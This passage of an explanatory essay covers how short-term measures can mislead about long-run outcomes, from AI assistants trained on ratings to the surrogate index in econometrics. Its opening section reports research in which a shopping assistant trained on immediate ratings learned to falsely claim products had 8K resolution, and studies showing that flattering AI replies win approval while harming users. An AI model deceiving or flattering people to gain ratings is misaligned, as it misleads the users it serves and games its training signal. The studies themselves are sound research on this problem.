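They tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the assistant. The customer's true benefit is 0 if they buy nothing, −1 if they buy a product without the feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any product with the feature divided by the price they paid. Buying the cheapest product with the feature therefore scores 1.

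Language models simulated the customers and raters. Training an assistant on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the true benefit fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and true benefit.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the two kinds of assistant. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and everyone rated the service again.

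| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | True benefit | Regretted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, so a company comparing the assistants on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Training an assistant on immediate ratings also made those ratings uninformative, since people's first ratings of that assistant had no significant correlation with their true benefit.

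The "later" ratings came moments after the first ones, and the experiment could use a table of product features to check whether a purchase had been a mistake, which a model advising someone to change careers can't do. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in a simulated outcome are less harmful than misled raters because the assistant can't influence those errors. This is true of deception, but an honest assistant could still learn to give bad advice from a simulator that wrongly predicts good results. The researchers also say that longer and more complicated consequences will need better simulations.

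Evidence from real conversations suggests that the incentive exists outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined whether conversations with AI assistants could disempower users, for instance by distorting their judgments or leading them to act against their own values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Ratings were lower when users showed signs that their value judgments or actions had already been distorted, and these users often expressed regret. Training a model on all the ratings would therefore tend to reward the risky conversations, unless enough users came back to report a bad result.

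An earlier set of experiments, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives stronger evidence about causes because it compared flattering and non-flattering responses to conflicts between people. In one analysis, flattery raised people's ratings of the response's quality by about 0.6 points and their willingness to use the AI again by about 0.8. It also lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by about 1.4 points and made them more certain that they were in the right.

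Neither study followed people for months or compared users of models trained with and without immediate ratings. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* came only from users who chose to give them. Together with the shopping study, these two studies make it likely that training on immediate approval can harm users later, but they don't show how much harm it has done in practice.

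### Predicting the long run from several early measures

A single early measure may miss much of what a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures to estimate a treatment's long-run effect. They use an experiment to find how the treatment changes the early measures, and a separate set of records to find how those measures relate to the long-run outcome. Those records need not include anyone who had the treatment.

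The method has three steps:

1. In the records, fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the early measures and people's background.
2. Apply this formula to everyone in the experiment. The predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2 points. In past school records, the chance of finishing school is 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in mathematics and 2 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. Smaller classes are therefore estimated to raise the chance of finishing school by 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 percentage points.

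This equals the true effect, apart from random error, if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Treated and untreated people are comparable once the researchers allow for background. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same background and early results, knowing who had the treatment gives no further information about the long-run outcome. The early measures must capture every route by which the treatment acts, and nothing unobserved may influence both them and the outcome.
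- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the long-run outcome in the same way in the records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two sets of data alone. To test them, researchers need long-run experimental results, which the method is meant to replace.

Such results exist for GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the city and county of Riverside, a trial from the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then recorded their employment for nine years. The programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over that time. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results and tried to predict them with records from 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their estimate with the average effect up to that point, in percentage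 points:

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate of the nine-year effect was almost exactly right. The effect measured up to then was nearly twice the nine-year effect because the programme's benefits faded. The index corrected for this fading by using records of how long jobs last.

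The success is less impressive for someone who has to use the method without knowing the long-term effect. With three quarters of data, the index was about a third too low, and nothing in the early results indicated that six quarters would be enough. A test for comparability also failed with six quarters, though the difference was small. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the early data were consistent with effects from −18.6 to 12.4 percentage points. Dropping comparability instead gave a range from −7.6 to 19.4 points. The programme's effect shrank but stayed positive, so this case doesn't test whether the index would detect a reversal.

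*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a surrogate index to predict 63-day effects from 14 days of data in 200 Netflix experiments. The experiments compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's recommendations with existing ones. About 95 per cent of the decisions on whether to launch a version matched those based on the full 63 days. Of the versions selected using the index, 79 per cent also merited launch on the 63-day results, and the index identified 65 per cent of all the versions that did. None of the versions selected turned out to be significantly harmful.

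The other two percentages imply that only about one version in ten was worth launching. Never launching anything would therefore have produced about 90 per cent agreement, compared with the 95 per cent reported. Some agreement was also guaranteed because the 14 early days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day outcome. The absence of harmful launches is better evidence, although a change in quality can take longer than two months to drive users away.

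In a third check, which covered a longer period, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, effects estimated with a surrogate index were indistinguishable from effects on actual revenue over 18 months. But using revenue over one to six months to choose which customers to target did not detectably improve on existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the paper had too little data to detect modest differences between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome.

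### Why the paradox defeats the index

In the surrogate paradox example, each unit of the surrogate is associated with 0.5 units of health in the records. The treatment raises the surrogate by 2 units, so the index estimates an effect of +1. The true effect is −0.5 because the treatment also does 1.5 units of harm that doesn't act through the surrogate, which violates surrogacy.

More data make an estimate based on a surrogate index more precise but do not correct its bias, just as more feedback does not correct the fixed bias in a wicked environment. The index usually varies less than the real outcome, so its confidence interval is narrower. With enough patients, a researcher could report an effect between 0.9 and 1.1 for a treatment that harms people.

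If researchers had applied the method to the heart drugs, they would have started with records of heart attack survivors, in which people with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer. Because the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the index would have predicted fewer deaths.

Adding early measures helps if one of them captures the harm. Suppose the treatment also raises a second measure by 1 unit, and the records show that each unit of it lowers health by 1.5 units. The index is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5, which gives the correct −0.5. But a researcher has to think of the right measure in advance, and the records have to include people in whom it varies for the same reason as in the trial. Records of patients who had never taken a drug that disturbs the heart's rhythm could not have shown how dangerous a disturbance caused by such a drug was.

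A different error arises when something missing from the data affects both the early measures and the outcome. The original method fails in this case, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction. In the news-site example, readers with more free time would both click more and be more loyal, so records would show a positive link between clicks and loyalty, and an index based on them would favour misleading headlines. The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop consider this kind of bias likely on most platforms and prefer to estimate the link from past randomized experiments, but few companies have enough long experiments of the same type.

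Past experiments can also become unreliable guides once people act on their results. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that users active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day 7, it will raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. The number a company needs depends on how rare reversals are. If 2 per cent of its launches eventually do harm, and its experiments are large enough to detect the harm, continuing the experiments on 20 randomly chosen launches gives it a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one reversal. Continuing 100 raises the chance to 87 per cent.
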